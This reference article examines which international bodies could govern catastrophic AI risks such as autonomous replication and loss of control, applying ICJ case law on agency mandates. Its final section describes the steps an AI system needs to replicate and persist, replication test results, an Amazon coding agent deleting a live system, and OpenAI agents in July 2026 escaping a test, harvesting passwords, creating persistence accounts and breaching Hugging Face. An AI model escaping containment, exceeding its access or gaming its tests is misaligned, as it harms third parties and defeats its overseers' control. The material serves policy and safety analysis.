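# Catastrophic AI capabilities outside every specialized agency's mandate

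## Why sector agencies leave some AI risks without a responsible body

Specialized agencies are international organizations that each work in one field, under their own treaty, and have a formal agreement with the United Nations. Many of them now work on artificial intelligence (AI) as it arises in their own fields. The World Health Organization (WHO) deals with AI in medical software, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) with AI in aviation safety, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) with AI in the management of telecom networks.

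Some AI capabilities that could do catastrophic harm do not belong to a particular sector, such as health or aviation. For example, a system that copies itself onto other people's computers is neither a health product nor an aircraft part. Whether any international body is responsible for it depends on each organization's mandate, meaning the subjects and powers that states have given it in its founding treaty and later decisions.

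### What a specialized agency is

Article 57 of the 1945 UN Charter defines specialized agencies as those that governments have founded by agreement and that have wide international responsibilities in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related fields". Article 63 allows the UN's Economic and Social Council to sign an agreement with each agency, which the General Assembly must then approve. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, where the heads of the UN's organizations meet, reprints both articles in *The Constitutional Background*.

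Such an agreement makes the agency a partner of the UN, not a department. *Establishment of the Advisory Centre within the United Nations System*, a background paper from the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, on where to place a new legal advice centre, counts fifteen specialized agencies. Each has a founding agreement that fixes its mandate, and each has its own governing bodies and its own budget, which typically comes from members' dues and voluntary contributions. UN rules on staff and money do not apply to an agency unless it adopts them. UN representatives may attend its meetings but not vote. Some agencies are older than the UN. The ITU, for example, continues a telegraph union founded in 1865, according to *The UN System Organizations* from UNGM, the UN's procurement portal.

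The Economic and Social Council can consult the agencies, make recommendations and ask for reports, but Article 63 gives it no power to issue orders. So nobody at UN headquarters can assign a new AI risk to the WHO or the ITU. The agency's member states would have to agree to add the risk to its work, within the limits of its treaty.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are not specialized agencies, although people often group them with these agencies. UNCITRAL classes both as "related organizations", whose agreements with the UN fall outside Articles 57 and 63, and the United Nations notes on its organization chart that both report to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Chief Executives Board states that the IAEA is not a specialized agency within the meaning of the Charter, but its handbook uses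 the term for all the organizations, including the IAEA. The difference matters for AI because proposals for an AI body often use the IAEA, rather than a specialized agency, as their model.

### Governing AI through the product, the operator and the place of use

The manufacturer of software that marks possible tumours on lung scans, for example, states an intended use, such as helping radiologists to read scans of adults. That statement gives a regulator most of what it needs to begin. The regulator can ask for trials on that kind of scan and patient, and can require a label and a record of later changes. The hospital that buys the software and the radiologist who relies on it also have duties.

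International bodies contribute to this process but do not run it. An ITU (2022) focus group sorted the considerations for AI in health into six areas, including intended use and clinical validation, data quality, and risk management over the product's whole life. The WHO wrote its *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* for developers, regulators, device manufacturers and health practitioners, and warns that it is not a regulatory framework or a policy. National device regulators also have their own forum outside the UN, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) also covers the device's full life cycle.

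National authorities retain the power to keep a bad device off the market. In aviation, similarly, ICAO audits how well states oversee their airlines but leaves enforcement to national bodies. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) observes that neither ICAO nor the WHO can enforce anything. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can close American airspace to flights from a country that ignores ICAO's standards.

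Sector-based governance works because there is a product with a stated purpose, an operator who owes a duty, and a place of use that an inspector can visit.

### Why the method fails for a general model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it on an enormous range of material and then finds out, partly by testing, what it can do. If the tests show that it is skilled at breaking into computer networks, that skill exists on the developer's servers before any hospital, airline or phone company has bought anything. Health and aviation regulators have no medical device or aircraft to inspect at that point. If the developer only uses the model internally, a sector agency may never encounter it, although someone could still steal it or lose control of it.

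Standards, which are much of what an agency like the ITU produces, are also weak at this point. The white paper acknowledges that market forces may give firms too little reason to write or adopt standards for fundamental research and other "transaction-distant systems and practices". A model that has not left the laboratory is one such system. Released models pose a different problem, because people can run reduced versions of some of them on an ordinary laptop, and the white paper says it is doubtful that anyone could track every copy.

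The alternative is model-based governance, which attaches duties to the model itself from training onwards, whatever its later use. It typically relies on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer or an authority must take further measures. Model-based rules cannot replace sector rules, because no test of a general model will show how often the tumour software misses a tumour in a particular clinic. Thresholds are also hard to set, for much the same reason that sector rules fail. According to the white paper, a general-purpose model has too many possible outcomes to foresee, so whoever defines a safety threshold would have to keep revising it.

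Five risks depend on rules of this second kind, at least in part.

- Autonomous replication is an AI system obtaining computing resources and running copies of itself without human approval. The copies could run on rented or hijacked machines in many countries, and shutting down the original would then not be enough.
- Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The concern is mainly with general agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with tools, in any field and not in one sector only. An agent could escape control in this sense without ever copying itself.
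- Large-scale persuasion is the use of AI to change what whole populations believe or do, for instance through conversations that the system fits to each person. The danger lies in the ability to persuade. The messages need not be false.
- AI-accelerated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It need not injure anyone directly, but it could bring on the other four risks faster than developers and governments can prepare for them.
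- A cross-sector capability is a single ability that threatens several sectors at once. Skill at exploiting software flaws, to take the earlier example, could serve against hospitals, power grids and air traffic control in the same week. Each sector's agency would then deal with its own share of the damage, while the source lay outside all of their fields.

### What the UN's own inventories contain

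In 2024 two groups within the UN system tried to establish what already existed. The first, which wrote the white paper, was an inter-agency group of more than 40 UN entities led jointly by the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. It sent a survey to 57 entities, received 44 replies and gathered over 50 instruments, which it sorted into four kinds.

| Kind of instrument | Examples | Connection with AI |
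|---|---|---|
| On AI itself | UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which 193 states adopted in 2021; over 100 ITU standards; WHO guidance on AI for health | Direct, either for ethics in general or for one sector |
| In neighbouring areas | Policies on data protection and data governance; a code of conduct on information integrity, still in preparation in 2024 | Through the data that AI systems use and the content that they spread |
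| International law that could apply | The human rights covenants; labour standards; copyright treaties; the Chicago Convention on civil aviation | By interpretation or extension |
| For other global problems | The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer; the WHO's tobacco convention | As a source of lessons |

The group states that it did not assess the quality of any of these instruments, so their number does not show how much protection they provide. The list offers little coverage of the five risks. UNESCO's Recommendation comes closest to a rule for models rather than products, because it covers AI from research and design to termination and includes human determination among its principles. However, it does not bind the states that adopted it. The texts on digital platforms and information integrity touch on persuasion. The Biological Weapons Convention is listed because AI could lower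 the barriers to making such weapons, which is part of the cross-sector problem. No title on the list mentions autonomous replication or the automation of AI research.

The paper called for further deliberation on whether the UN system can play any role in "existential AI risks" (risks to humanity's survival) and in complex AI-driven attacks on state assets. When a survey for the paper asked UN entities which AI risks the UN should put first, most named bias, discrimination and the digital divide among their top three. These harms are real, but they are close to what many of the agencies already work on, so the ranking may reflect existing mandates as much as any judgement of danger. The answers also date from late 2023, when general-purpose AI agents were much weaker.

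The second group was the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose members served in a personal capacity. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), contains the most cited finding on this subject, which is that many UN entities touch on AI governance but none covers it comprehensively, because their mandates are specific. Using the white paper's material, the Advisory Body counted 27 instruments in particular domains that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 documents that focus on AI, none of them binding.

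According to a footnote in the same report, the gap also lasts because each agency deals with a matching ministry in its member states. UNESCO deals with ministries of education, science and culture, the ITU with telecommunications ministries, and the International Labour Organization with labour ministries. A risk that no agency covers will probably have no ministry responsible for it either, so the delegates who would have to raise it at an agency's assembly may have no instructions on it.

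The finding represents a majority consensus among the members and does not bind any government. The members assessed AI governance as a whole rather than catastrophic capabilities in particular, and they expected their analysis to be out of date within months.

### The case that other law and other bodies suffice

Bank robbers go to prison even though no specialized agency handles bank robbery. Someone who doubts that AI needs new institutions can make the same point about all five risks, and the argument has considerable merit.

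International law already applies to what states do with AI and to much of what they let companies do. According to the white paper, states can readily extend existing legal frameworks to harms from AI. Its main example is human rights law, which is technology-neutral and obliges states to respect, protect and fulfil rights. On this view, a state that tolerates mass manipulation of its citizens may breach its obligations even if no treaty mentions AI.

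States can also act by themselves. An international organization can address only the subjects its members assigned to it, whereas a legislature can regulate almost anything on its own territory. Most of the companies that build AI models or supply their chips and computing power are in a handful of countries, so a few governments could in principle regulate most of them. The Advisory Body noted that new national and regional institutions were already addressing the gaps that specialized mandates leave, citing institutions in Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

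Finally, existing bodies can work together. The white paper favours a "network of networks", and the ITU already develops AI standards with the WHO for health and with the Food and Agriculture Organization for farming. The Advisory Body also thought that existing efforts could offer an efficient path if they were properly coordinated. Many of those it consulted saw no case yet for a body with powers to monitor and enforce rules on AI as a technology.

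This argument is largely convincing about law but weaker about who does the work. A general duty to protect people's rights helps settle who was at fault after harm occurs, but it does not make anyone responsible for testing a model before release or responding when copies of it turn up on servers in nine countries. National institutes can test models, but only where their own law or the developer's consent gives them access. A network has only the powers of its members. Coordination could solve most of the problem if each member can do part of the work, as may well be the case for a capability that threatens both hospitals and power grids. But if no member is allowed to examine a model before deployment, adding another member without access does not fill that gap.

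Overlapping mandates also cause problems, as they did when the UN Security Council met on the dangers of AI in September 2026. According to an opinion article in IPS Journal the following month, the Council's peace and security mandate kept it from a wider discussion, and many members said its work should not impinge on other UN agencies active on AI. In the article's words, "When everyone is in charge, no one is." This is one critic's view, and the main complaint was that the meeting neglected jobs and inequality. Still, the members' deference is easy to understand when each body has a claim to only part of the issue.

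The lack of a dedicated agency is weak evidence of a mandate gap by itself. A mandate gap exists when no body has everything needed to manage a risk: a remit that covers the subject, the necessary powers and access, a duty to act, and sufficient reach. An organization that lacks just one of these may be unable to help.

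## How to test whether a mandate covers an AI capability

The leading authority on how far a specialized agency's mandate extends is *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. The court declined to answer a question from the WHO because the question lay outside the WHO's mandate. Most of the opinion's reasoning also applies to AI.

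### The WHO's question about nuclear weapons

In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote, asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO Constitution, given the effects on health and the environment. The Assembly reasoned in its resolution that no health service could do much after even one nuclear explosion, so the only useful measure was prevention, and that to prevent an explosion states needed to know whether using the weapons was lawful.

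An agency can obtain an advisory opinion only if the General Assembly has authorized it to ask, the question is a legal one, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO had authorization, and the Court also accepted that its question was legal, regardless of the politics behind it, so only the question of scope remained.

The Court started from the World Health Organization's founding treaty, its *Constitution* (1946). Article 1 makes the highest possible level of health for all peoples the organization's objective, and Article 2 lists 22 functions for pursuing it, none of which mentions whether a hazardous activity is legal. The Court read the list fairly generously, holding that the WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, "or of any other hazardous activity", and may take preventive measures to protect people in case someone uses the weapons.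 But the WHO had asked about the legality of using them, and the injuries would be the same whether an attack was lawful or not, so the answer would not change what the WHO had to do about them.

The Court also rejected the argument from prevention, holding that the WHO could take only those preventive steps that fall within its listed functions. It cited a 1987 report by a group that the WHO's Director-General had set up. The group had called preventing nuclear war the only approach to its health effects, but had added that outlining the political steps was not its job. It thought the WHO could contribute by spreading information about the medical consequences and strengthening cooperation on health.

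Under the principle of speciality, an international organization may act only within the purposes its members gave it. The principle also leaves room to act within those purposes. The Court quoted an older ruling that a commission for the river Danube had only the functions in its statute but could exercise them "to their full extent" wherever the statute set no restriction.

The Court gave a further reason, which applies to UN agencies in particular. The UN has general powers and the agencies have sectoral ones, so an agency may not encroach on the rest of the system. The use of force, the regulation of armaments and disarmament belong to the UN itself. If an agency could rule on a weapon merely because the weapon might affect its objectives, the Court thought, the idea of a specialized agency would lose nearly all meaning. The Court declined the WHO's request by eleven votes to three. It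 objected to the WHO raising the question rather than to the subject, since the same hearings also covered the General Assembly's own question about nuclear weapons.

By this reasoning, an agency can prepare for and respond to the harm AI does in its own field without having any authority over the cause. ICAO, for example, could write procedures for air traffic centres that lose their computers to a self-copying AI system, but it could not decide whether a company may train such a system.

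The analogy is imperfect. The passage on armaments does not obviously apply to an AI model that nobody treats as a weapon, so agencies may have somewhat more room than the WHO had in 1996. Effects are also harder to separate from causes in software. A rule that hospitals must disconnect certain machines plainly concerns effects, but a rule that model developers must warn hospitals about a newly discovered flaw partly concerns both.

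### Implied powers and the silence of old treaties

Organizations also have powers that their founding documents don't expressly state. In 1948, after a series of attacks and other tragic events had harmed people working for the UN, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could demand compensation from the state responsible. The UN Charter does not expressly allow the UN to claim for harm to the victims themselves, but the Court found in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) that it could.

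The Court reasoned from the UN's tasks, which include sending people on missions to disturbed parts of the world. Their home governments may have no legal ground for a claim, or may not want to make one. Someone who has to rely on a home government for protection may also lose the independence that the job requires. The UN therefore has to be able to protect its own people, which includes being able to bring claims. More generally, the Court held that an organization has implied powers, which its treaty confers "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". *Jural Personality of the United Nations*, a journal comment on the opinion, observes that the Court went beyond the Charter's articles when it let the UN bring claims against non-members as well.

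Specialized agencies can use the doctrine too. The Court took it from a 1926 opinion on whether the International Labour Organization could incidentally regulate the work that employers do themselves.

For AI, implied powers mostly give an agency additional means to carry out functions it already has. The WHO's Constitution, for example, does not mention software, but the WHO can probably hire machine-learning engineers, build a reference set of scans for testing diagnostic tools, and sign agreements with developers to obtain data. The doctrine does not extend a mandate to a new subject, because an implied power must be essential to an existing duty. The Court applied that limit in 1996, when it found that authority over the legality of nuclear weapons was not a necessary implication of the WHO's Constitution. The 1949 opinion also concerned claims against governments, and nothing in it supports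 the much larger step of forcing a private company to open its servers.

The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) is good evidence that treaties from the 1940s can cover AI even though their drafters had never heard of it. The 1948 labour convention at issue never uses the word "strike" (Los Angeles Times, *United Nations’ top court says right to strike is protected*, 2026). The Court still found that the convention protects strikes, because they fall within the ordinary meaning of the "activities" that it entitles unions to organize. The Court also held that a treaty's silence on an issue does not necessarily exclude the issue.

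The same case shows how easily an agency can satisfy the condition on scope when it stays close to its own work. The ILO had asked about one of its own fundamental conventions, and the Court dealt with the point in a single paragraph. According to the Third World Network, the judges agreed unanimously that they could hear the request, although four dissented on the right to strike. The case supports a broad reading of a mandate only indirectly, because it concerned a labour convention rather than an agency's constitution. Advisory opinions also carry considerable weight but are not legally binding. Still, a government that wants an agency to take up an AI risk needs to show that the treaty's ordinary meaning, context and purpose extend to that risk, even if the treaty doesn't mention AI.

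### The five-question test

The Court's cases help settle which subjects an organization may address and which unwritten powers come with them. An organization can have authority over the subject and the necessary powers but still be unable to manage a risk, because it cannot inspect the model or because the developer's country has never joined. The five-question test therefore also covers access and membership. The test is this reference's own, and no court or treaty prescribes it.

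- Subject: do the purposes in the treaty include the risk itself, or only some of its effects?
- Power: can the body bind states, can it inspect, or can it only advise?
- Access: can it see models, records of computing use or incident reports without relying on the developer's goodwill?
- Trigger: does a defined event, such as a test result above a capability threshold, oblige the body to act?
- Reach: do its rules bind the states that host the developers?

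The test starts with the agency's founding treaty, then moves to any binding rules that members have adopted under it. Strategies, websites and speeches come last. It is acceptable to conclude that the mandate covers the capability only in part, and this is probably the most common result.

An agency that lacks access might get it through an agreement with developers, and if it lacks a trigger, its members might create one by a decision at their next assembly. A missing subject is harder to fix because the members have to amend the treaty or agree to read it more broadly. States have done both, with mixed results.

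The test does not measure money, staff or political will, so a body could pass on all five questions and still do nothing. It also assesses bodies one at a time, so it can miss a combination that works, as it does with medical software.

### The WHO and two AI systems

Suppose the WHO's lawyers have to advise on two systems. One is the software from the earlier example that marks possible tumours on lung scans. The other is a frontier model that, according to its developer's pre-release tests, could substantially help someone design a pathogen.

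| Question | Software that reads lung scans | General model that could help design a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Yes | In part: outbreaks and preparation for them, but probably not the model itself |
| Power | Binding standards are possible | Binding rules on outbreaks, only advice on models |
| Access | Indirect, through national regulators | Only what the developer or a government volunteers |
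| Trigger | None for the WHO, but a national review before sale | None until there is an outbreak |
| Reach | Good, because each member controls its own hospitals | Poor, because it depends on the developer's home state |

The scan software is squarely within the WHO's subject, because Article 2 of the WHO Constitution lists standardizing diagnostic procedures "as necessary" among the organization's functions. Article 21 lets the Health Assembly adopt regulations on standards for diagnostic procedures in international use (reprinted in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974). Such regulations take effect for all members after due notice, except those that reject them or enter reservations in time. The Assembly could therefore plausibly adopt binding rules on how to validate a diagnostic algorithm, though so far it has left the matter to guidance. A neighbouring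 clause on biological, pharmaceutical "and similar products" would be a weaker basis, because it concerns their safety, purity and potency, and software has no purity or potency in that sense.

The WHO cannot demand the company's files, but national device regulators can, because the company needs their approval before it sells to hospitals. Its application also obliges them to review the product, and they can then share what they learn. The company's location matters little, since Kenyan authorities can refuse an American firm that wants to sell its software in Kenya. The WHO alone would fail this test on access and trigger, but together with national regulators it can cover the product reasonably well.

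Every answer becomes worse for the general model.

Whether the model falls within the WHO's subject is debatable. Under the 1996 opinion, the WHO can clearly prepare for an engineered outbreak, for instance by planning vaccines and improving disease surveillance. The best argument that it can go further is that Article 21 also allows regulations on "other procedures designed to prevent the international spread of disease". Read literally, that phrase includes a safety test before a model's release.

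The narrower reading of the phrase, which keeps the WHO out of decisions about releasing models, seems more likely to prevail, for three reasons. First, the phrase comes straight after "sanitary and quarantine requirements", which suggests border controls and disinfection. Second, the Court refused in 1996 to treat prevention as a reason to extend the WHO's powers beyond its listed functions. Third, if the pathogen would be a weapon, the regulation of armaments belongs to the UN itself, although this argument is weaker when the likely user is a lone criminal rather than an army. The outcome is not certain, and three of the fourteen judges in 1996 disagreed even with the refusal to answer the WHO's question.

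Implied powers do little at present to bring AI capabilities within an agency's mandate. The WHO, for example, would have to show that it cannot carry out its duties on disease without examining AI models, and it has managed outbreaks for decades without doing so. Its argument would be much stronger if AI-designed pathogens regularly caused outbreaks, even with no change to the text of its mandate.

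Even on the broader reading, the WHO would still face practical difficulties. It may recommend measures on international health matters and propose treaties, but a recommendation does not bind a developer and a treaty binds only the states that join it. The test results stay with the company unless it shares them or a government obtains them. The International Health Regulations (2005) require states to notify the WHO of events that may amount to an international health emergency. States would recognize a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases as such an event, but they would be far less likely to treat an alarming score in a company's laboratory as one. The first duty to inform the WHO would therefore probably arise after people had fallen ill.

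The last difficulty is whether the WHO's authority reaches the developers. The United States, home to several of the leading ones, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO after a year. Its departure matters greatly for a general model, because the rules would have to apply where the company trains it, but makes little difference to the scan software, because hospitals elsewhere still answer to their own regulators. The WHO can still ask developers for their results and publish advice on which biological capabilities deserve most concern. Both would be useful, but they depend on voluntary cooperation.

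### Eight bodies and their founding texts

Similar questions arise for the other bodies proposed for handling AI risks. The table gives each body's purpose and strongest power, based on its founding text as amended. It includes the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the specialized agency for shipping, and the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without an organization of its own.

| Body and founding text | Purpose | Strongest power | Access to AI developers |
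|---|---|---|---|
| WHO (Constitution, 1946) | The highest possible level of health for all peoples | Health regulations that bind every member that does not opt out | None |
| ITU (present Constitution, 1992) | International cooperation to improve telecommunications and use them rationally | Binding regulations on radio use and international telecom services | None by right, although companies can join its technical work |
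| IMO (Convention, 1948) | Cooperation between governments on shipping, including safety at sea | Drafting treaties, which bind the states that join them | None |
| IAEA (Statute, 1956) | Peaceful use of atomic energy, without assistance to military purposes | Inspection of sites, records and people where safeguards apply | None, because its inspections concern nuclear activities |
| OPCW (Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993) | Carrying out the ban on chemical weapons | Inspection, including short-notice inspection of any location in a member state on another member's request | Only in a case of suspected breach of the chemical weapons ban |
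| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | A ban on developing, making and keeping biological weapons | A member's right to complain to the Security Council | None, and it has no inspectors |
| UNESCO (Constitution, 1945) | Peace and security through education, science and culture | Adopting treaties and recommendations, which members must put before their own authorities | None |
| Security Council (UN Charter, 1945) | International peace and security | Decisions that all UN members must carry out, including sanctions | None of its own, but it could order states to provide it |

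None of the eight has a general right to examine an AI model or a developer's records. Powers and relevant subjects also tend to belong to different organizations. UNESCO has perhaps the widest claim to AI as a subject, since its purposes include science, but it cannot stop a training run. The IAEA and the OPCW have the strongest inspection rights, but these cover nuclear activities and chemical weapons, respectively.

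Unlike the other bodies, the Security Council passes the test on power. The Charter obliges members to "accept and carry out" its decisions, as the International Court of Justice noted in 1949. If the Council found that a runaway AI system threatened international peace, it could legally order states to shut down data centres. It would still fail on access and trigger, because it has no AI inspectors and no event compels it to act. Any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, and two of them, the United States and China, host many of the leading developers.

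The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination cautions that auditing methods from aviation, shipping and nuclear energy need adjustment before they are applied to AI, which is far more decentralized. The think-tank writer Nabil goes further in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*. He argues that an inspectorate like the IAEA would suit AI much less well than nuclear energy, because nuclear energy depends on reactors and fissile material, whereas AI depends largely on data, algorithms and expertise that are easier to obtain. His argument is strong for small models and for copies that people already hold. It is weaker for frontier models because, as Nabil himself observes, advanced capabilities are concentrated in a handful of countries and companies, which should make inspection easier.

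Nabil mainly proposes that each UN body handle AI within its existing field. His examples are autonomous weapons, facial recognition and the use of AI for economic development. This view does fairly well on the five-question test's question about subject, because each example belongs to an established area of international work. None of them resembles the general model in the WHO example. Nabil thinks the long-term risks are too unclear for a general agency at present, though he accepts that some problems may eventually need new institutions. He also notes that states struggle to agree even on narrow questions such as autonomous weapons, so when existing mandates fail the test, that does not prove that a new body would do better.

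### Activity that looks like a mandate

The most common error is to treat a report or a conference as a mandate. The WHO's 1993 resolution cited years of its work on nuclear war, and the International Court of Justice examined that work item by item. The reports and resolutions dealt with effects on health, health services and the environment, and none dealt with legality. The WHO had also attended conferences on international law and helped with a code of practice on moving radioactive waste across borders. The Court found this unsurprising but did not accept that such activities gave the WHO a mandate beyond its Constitution.

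The same caution applies to the UN system's AI documents. The white paper from the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination recommends presenting the system's AI instruments to member states as "a combined toolbox", but it gives no agency any new power. An agency that hosts an AI summit gains contacts and expertise, which may be valuable, but no authority over the companies that attend.

A successful vote does not show that a mandate covers an issue. The World Health Assembly adopted its request for an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons by the required majority, and the UN General Assembly later welcomed it. In 1996, the International Court of Justice held that correct procedure could not cure a lack of competence, and it read the General Assembly's welcome as political support only. In practice, though, an organization is the first judge of its own mandate, and its view may stand for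 years if nobody objects. A modest AI programme that every member likes will probably never face a legal challenge, but one that burdens a developer's home state could well meet the same objection as the 1996 request, that it falls outside the organization's competence.

An agency's past practice can be evidence of what its mandate covers. In its 2026 opinion on the right to strike under an ILO convention, the International Court of Justice indicated that it could give "great weight" to decisions by the ILO's supervisory bodies going back to 1952. A significant majority of the convention's parties had accepted or endorsed the bodies' interpretation, but a number of states had objected, so the Court did not treat it as the agreed practice of all the parties. The Court used the decisions only to confirm a reading it had already reached from the text. An agency that began work on frontier models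 a few years ago has no comparable record of practice.

The other frequent error is to assume that an agency has the power to act on a subject because its mandate covers that subject. Article 2 of the WHO's Constitution ends with a broad function, "to take all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization". The WHO relied on these words in 1993, but the Court found no sufficient connection between the question the WHO had asked and its functions. Someone applying the clause to a dangerous AI model should next look for an article that lets the WHO enter a laboratory, demand test results or halt a release, and the Constitution has no such article.

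## Autonomous replication and loss of control over general agents

Autonomous replication and loss of control are different risks, but each makes the other worse. An AI system is much harder to stop when it runs copies of itself on machines its developer doesn't own, but a system that can copy itself is not very dangerous if people can reliably stop it. Until 2026, the evidence on both risks came mostly from laboratory tests. In the summer of that year, AI agents broke into an outside company's servers and accessed a government database, so there are now real cases to check the agencies' mandates against.

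### What a system needs in order to replicate

A language model is a set of files. The largest files hold its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and running the model requires loading those weights onto powerful chips. An agent combines the model with a program that gives it a task, carries out the model's commands and keeps notes on progress.

To replicate, a system must first obtain computing resources. It could rent a server, which normally requires an account, a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity, or it could run on someone else's machine without permission. It then has to copy the model, which is easy if anyone can download the weights but hard if the developer guards them. Finally, the copy has to keep running, which means paying the bills, restarting after a crash and moving elsewhere when a provider closes the account.

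An agent may not always need to copy the model's weights. It can instead query a model that a company hosts over the internet, so only the small program and its notes have to move. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control, argues that weight theft is becoming less central for this reason. Newer models owe more of their ability to the computation they do while answering, and a few cloud providers do most of that computation. An agent that uses a hosted model can spread more easily, but it depends on a company that could cut it off.

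### How evaluators test replication

Releasing a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads would be risky, so evaluators break replication into parts and test each part in an enclosed environment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the best-known of these tests, RepliBench, in April 2025. RepliBench's 65 tasks fall into 20 families and cover four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the developer's storage, installing the model on new machines, and persisting there.

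Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the five models in the study. With ten attempts at each task, it scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, or in 9 if only the hardest versions count. The models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of them posed a credible threat of replicating at the time.

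Those results are now largely out of date. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reported a success rate of over 60% on its replication evaluations, up from under 5% two years earlier. It cautioned that the tests simplify the real world, and that a model that passes might still fail on the open internet, where cloud providers look for fraud and close suspicious accounts.

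A score of 60% on the parts is hard to translate into a chance of replicating. Suppose replication takes four stages and a system passes each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete all four in about 13% of attempts, and ten attempts would give it roughly a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. In reality the stages are not independent, and a strict identity check, for instance, might stop every attempt. The same score is therefore compatible with a small danger or a large one, and evaluators would need to test the whole chain to tell which.

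In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues judged that an agent would need abilities that current systems had not fully demonstrated to escape and gather resources by itself, but that the gap was narrowing rapidly. Agents showed some of these abilities in the July incident described below, when they obtained passwords, ran commands on outside machines and created accounts that let them keep their access. These are parts of replication, but OpenAI does not describe any agent copying a model onto an outside machine. The American entrepreneur Andrew Yang has claimed that the agents left self-replicating code on web forums, but Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* notes that nobody has confirmed this.

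### Three conditions and three degrees of loss of control

In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that people could lose control of an AI system if it has a misaligned goal, is capable enough to pursue that goal, and operates in an environment that lets it do so. He was speaking as co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The Panel included his statement in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

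A goal is misaligned when the system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. For example, an agent whose developer rewarded it for high test scores may look for ways to cheat. The relevant capability might be skill at breaking into networks. The environment includes everything around the model, such as its internet access, the passwords it can reach and the people monitoring it. Separating goal, capability and environment helps assign responsibility because different people can change each of them. Only the developer can retrain the model, while cloud providers and the owners of other networks partly control the environment. Those owners may not have heard of the model until it reaches their networks.

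Events also differ greatly in how bad they are. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), whose corresponding author is at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, grades them into three degrees by severity and persistence.

- Deviation: a system acts against its operators' intentions, but the harm is limited and people can put it right.
- Bounded loss of control: the harm is severe, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost.
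- Strict loss of control: people cannot regain control, and the harm is permanent or close to it.

The *Playbook* placed twelve scenarios from the literature on a graph, using economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. The graph's axes are arbitrary, so the borders between the degrees are a matter of judgement. Bollinger and colleagues describe an event that fits the lowest degree well. In December 2025, an AI coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug at Amazon's cloud business instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

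Any duty to report incidents needs a threshold. If the threshold is bounded loss of control, the first report may come after severe harm has occurred. If it is any deviation, the authority will receive a huge number of reports about minor errors, such as an agent deleting the wrong file. A sensible threshold probably includes some deviations but not others, depending less on the damage than on what the agent did, such as leaving its test environment or hiding its actions.

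### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. The account below follows OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

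| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI notices such activity around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test | OpenAI's responders trace the alert to the test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software store, and take it offline | OpenAI, and the software's vendor a day later |
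| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and agents reach the internet again | OpenAI's responders do not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's own data | Neither company has yet linked the attack to OpenAI's test |
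| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity in its research systems | OpenAI, which sees no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and the two companies compare their findings | Hugging Face learns that the agents were probably OpenAI's |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident | The public |

OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' attack a week after it ended. Its own monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery, and the link to the attack became clear when Hugging Face recognized some of the passwords OpenAI had found. An early analysis, IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, put OpenAI's discovery at 18 or 19 July, but the company's later report dates the alert to 19 July and the link to Hugging Face to 20 July.

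The damage was limited. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and service passwords, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. On the three-degree scale, the incident was a deviation. Shutting everything down still took nine days. OpenAI began containing the agents on 20 July, stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and shut down a remaining version from the same family on 29 July.

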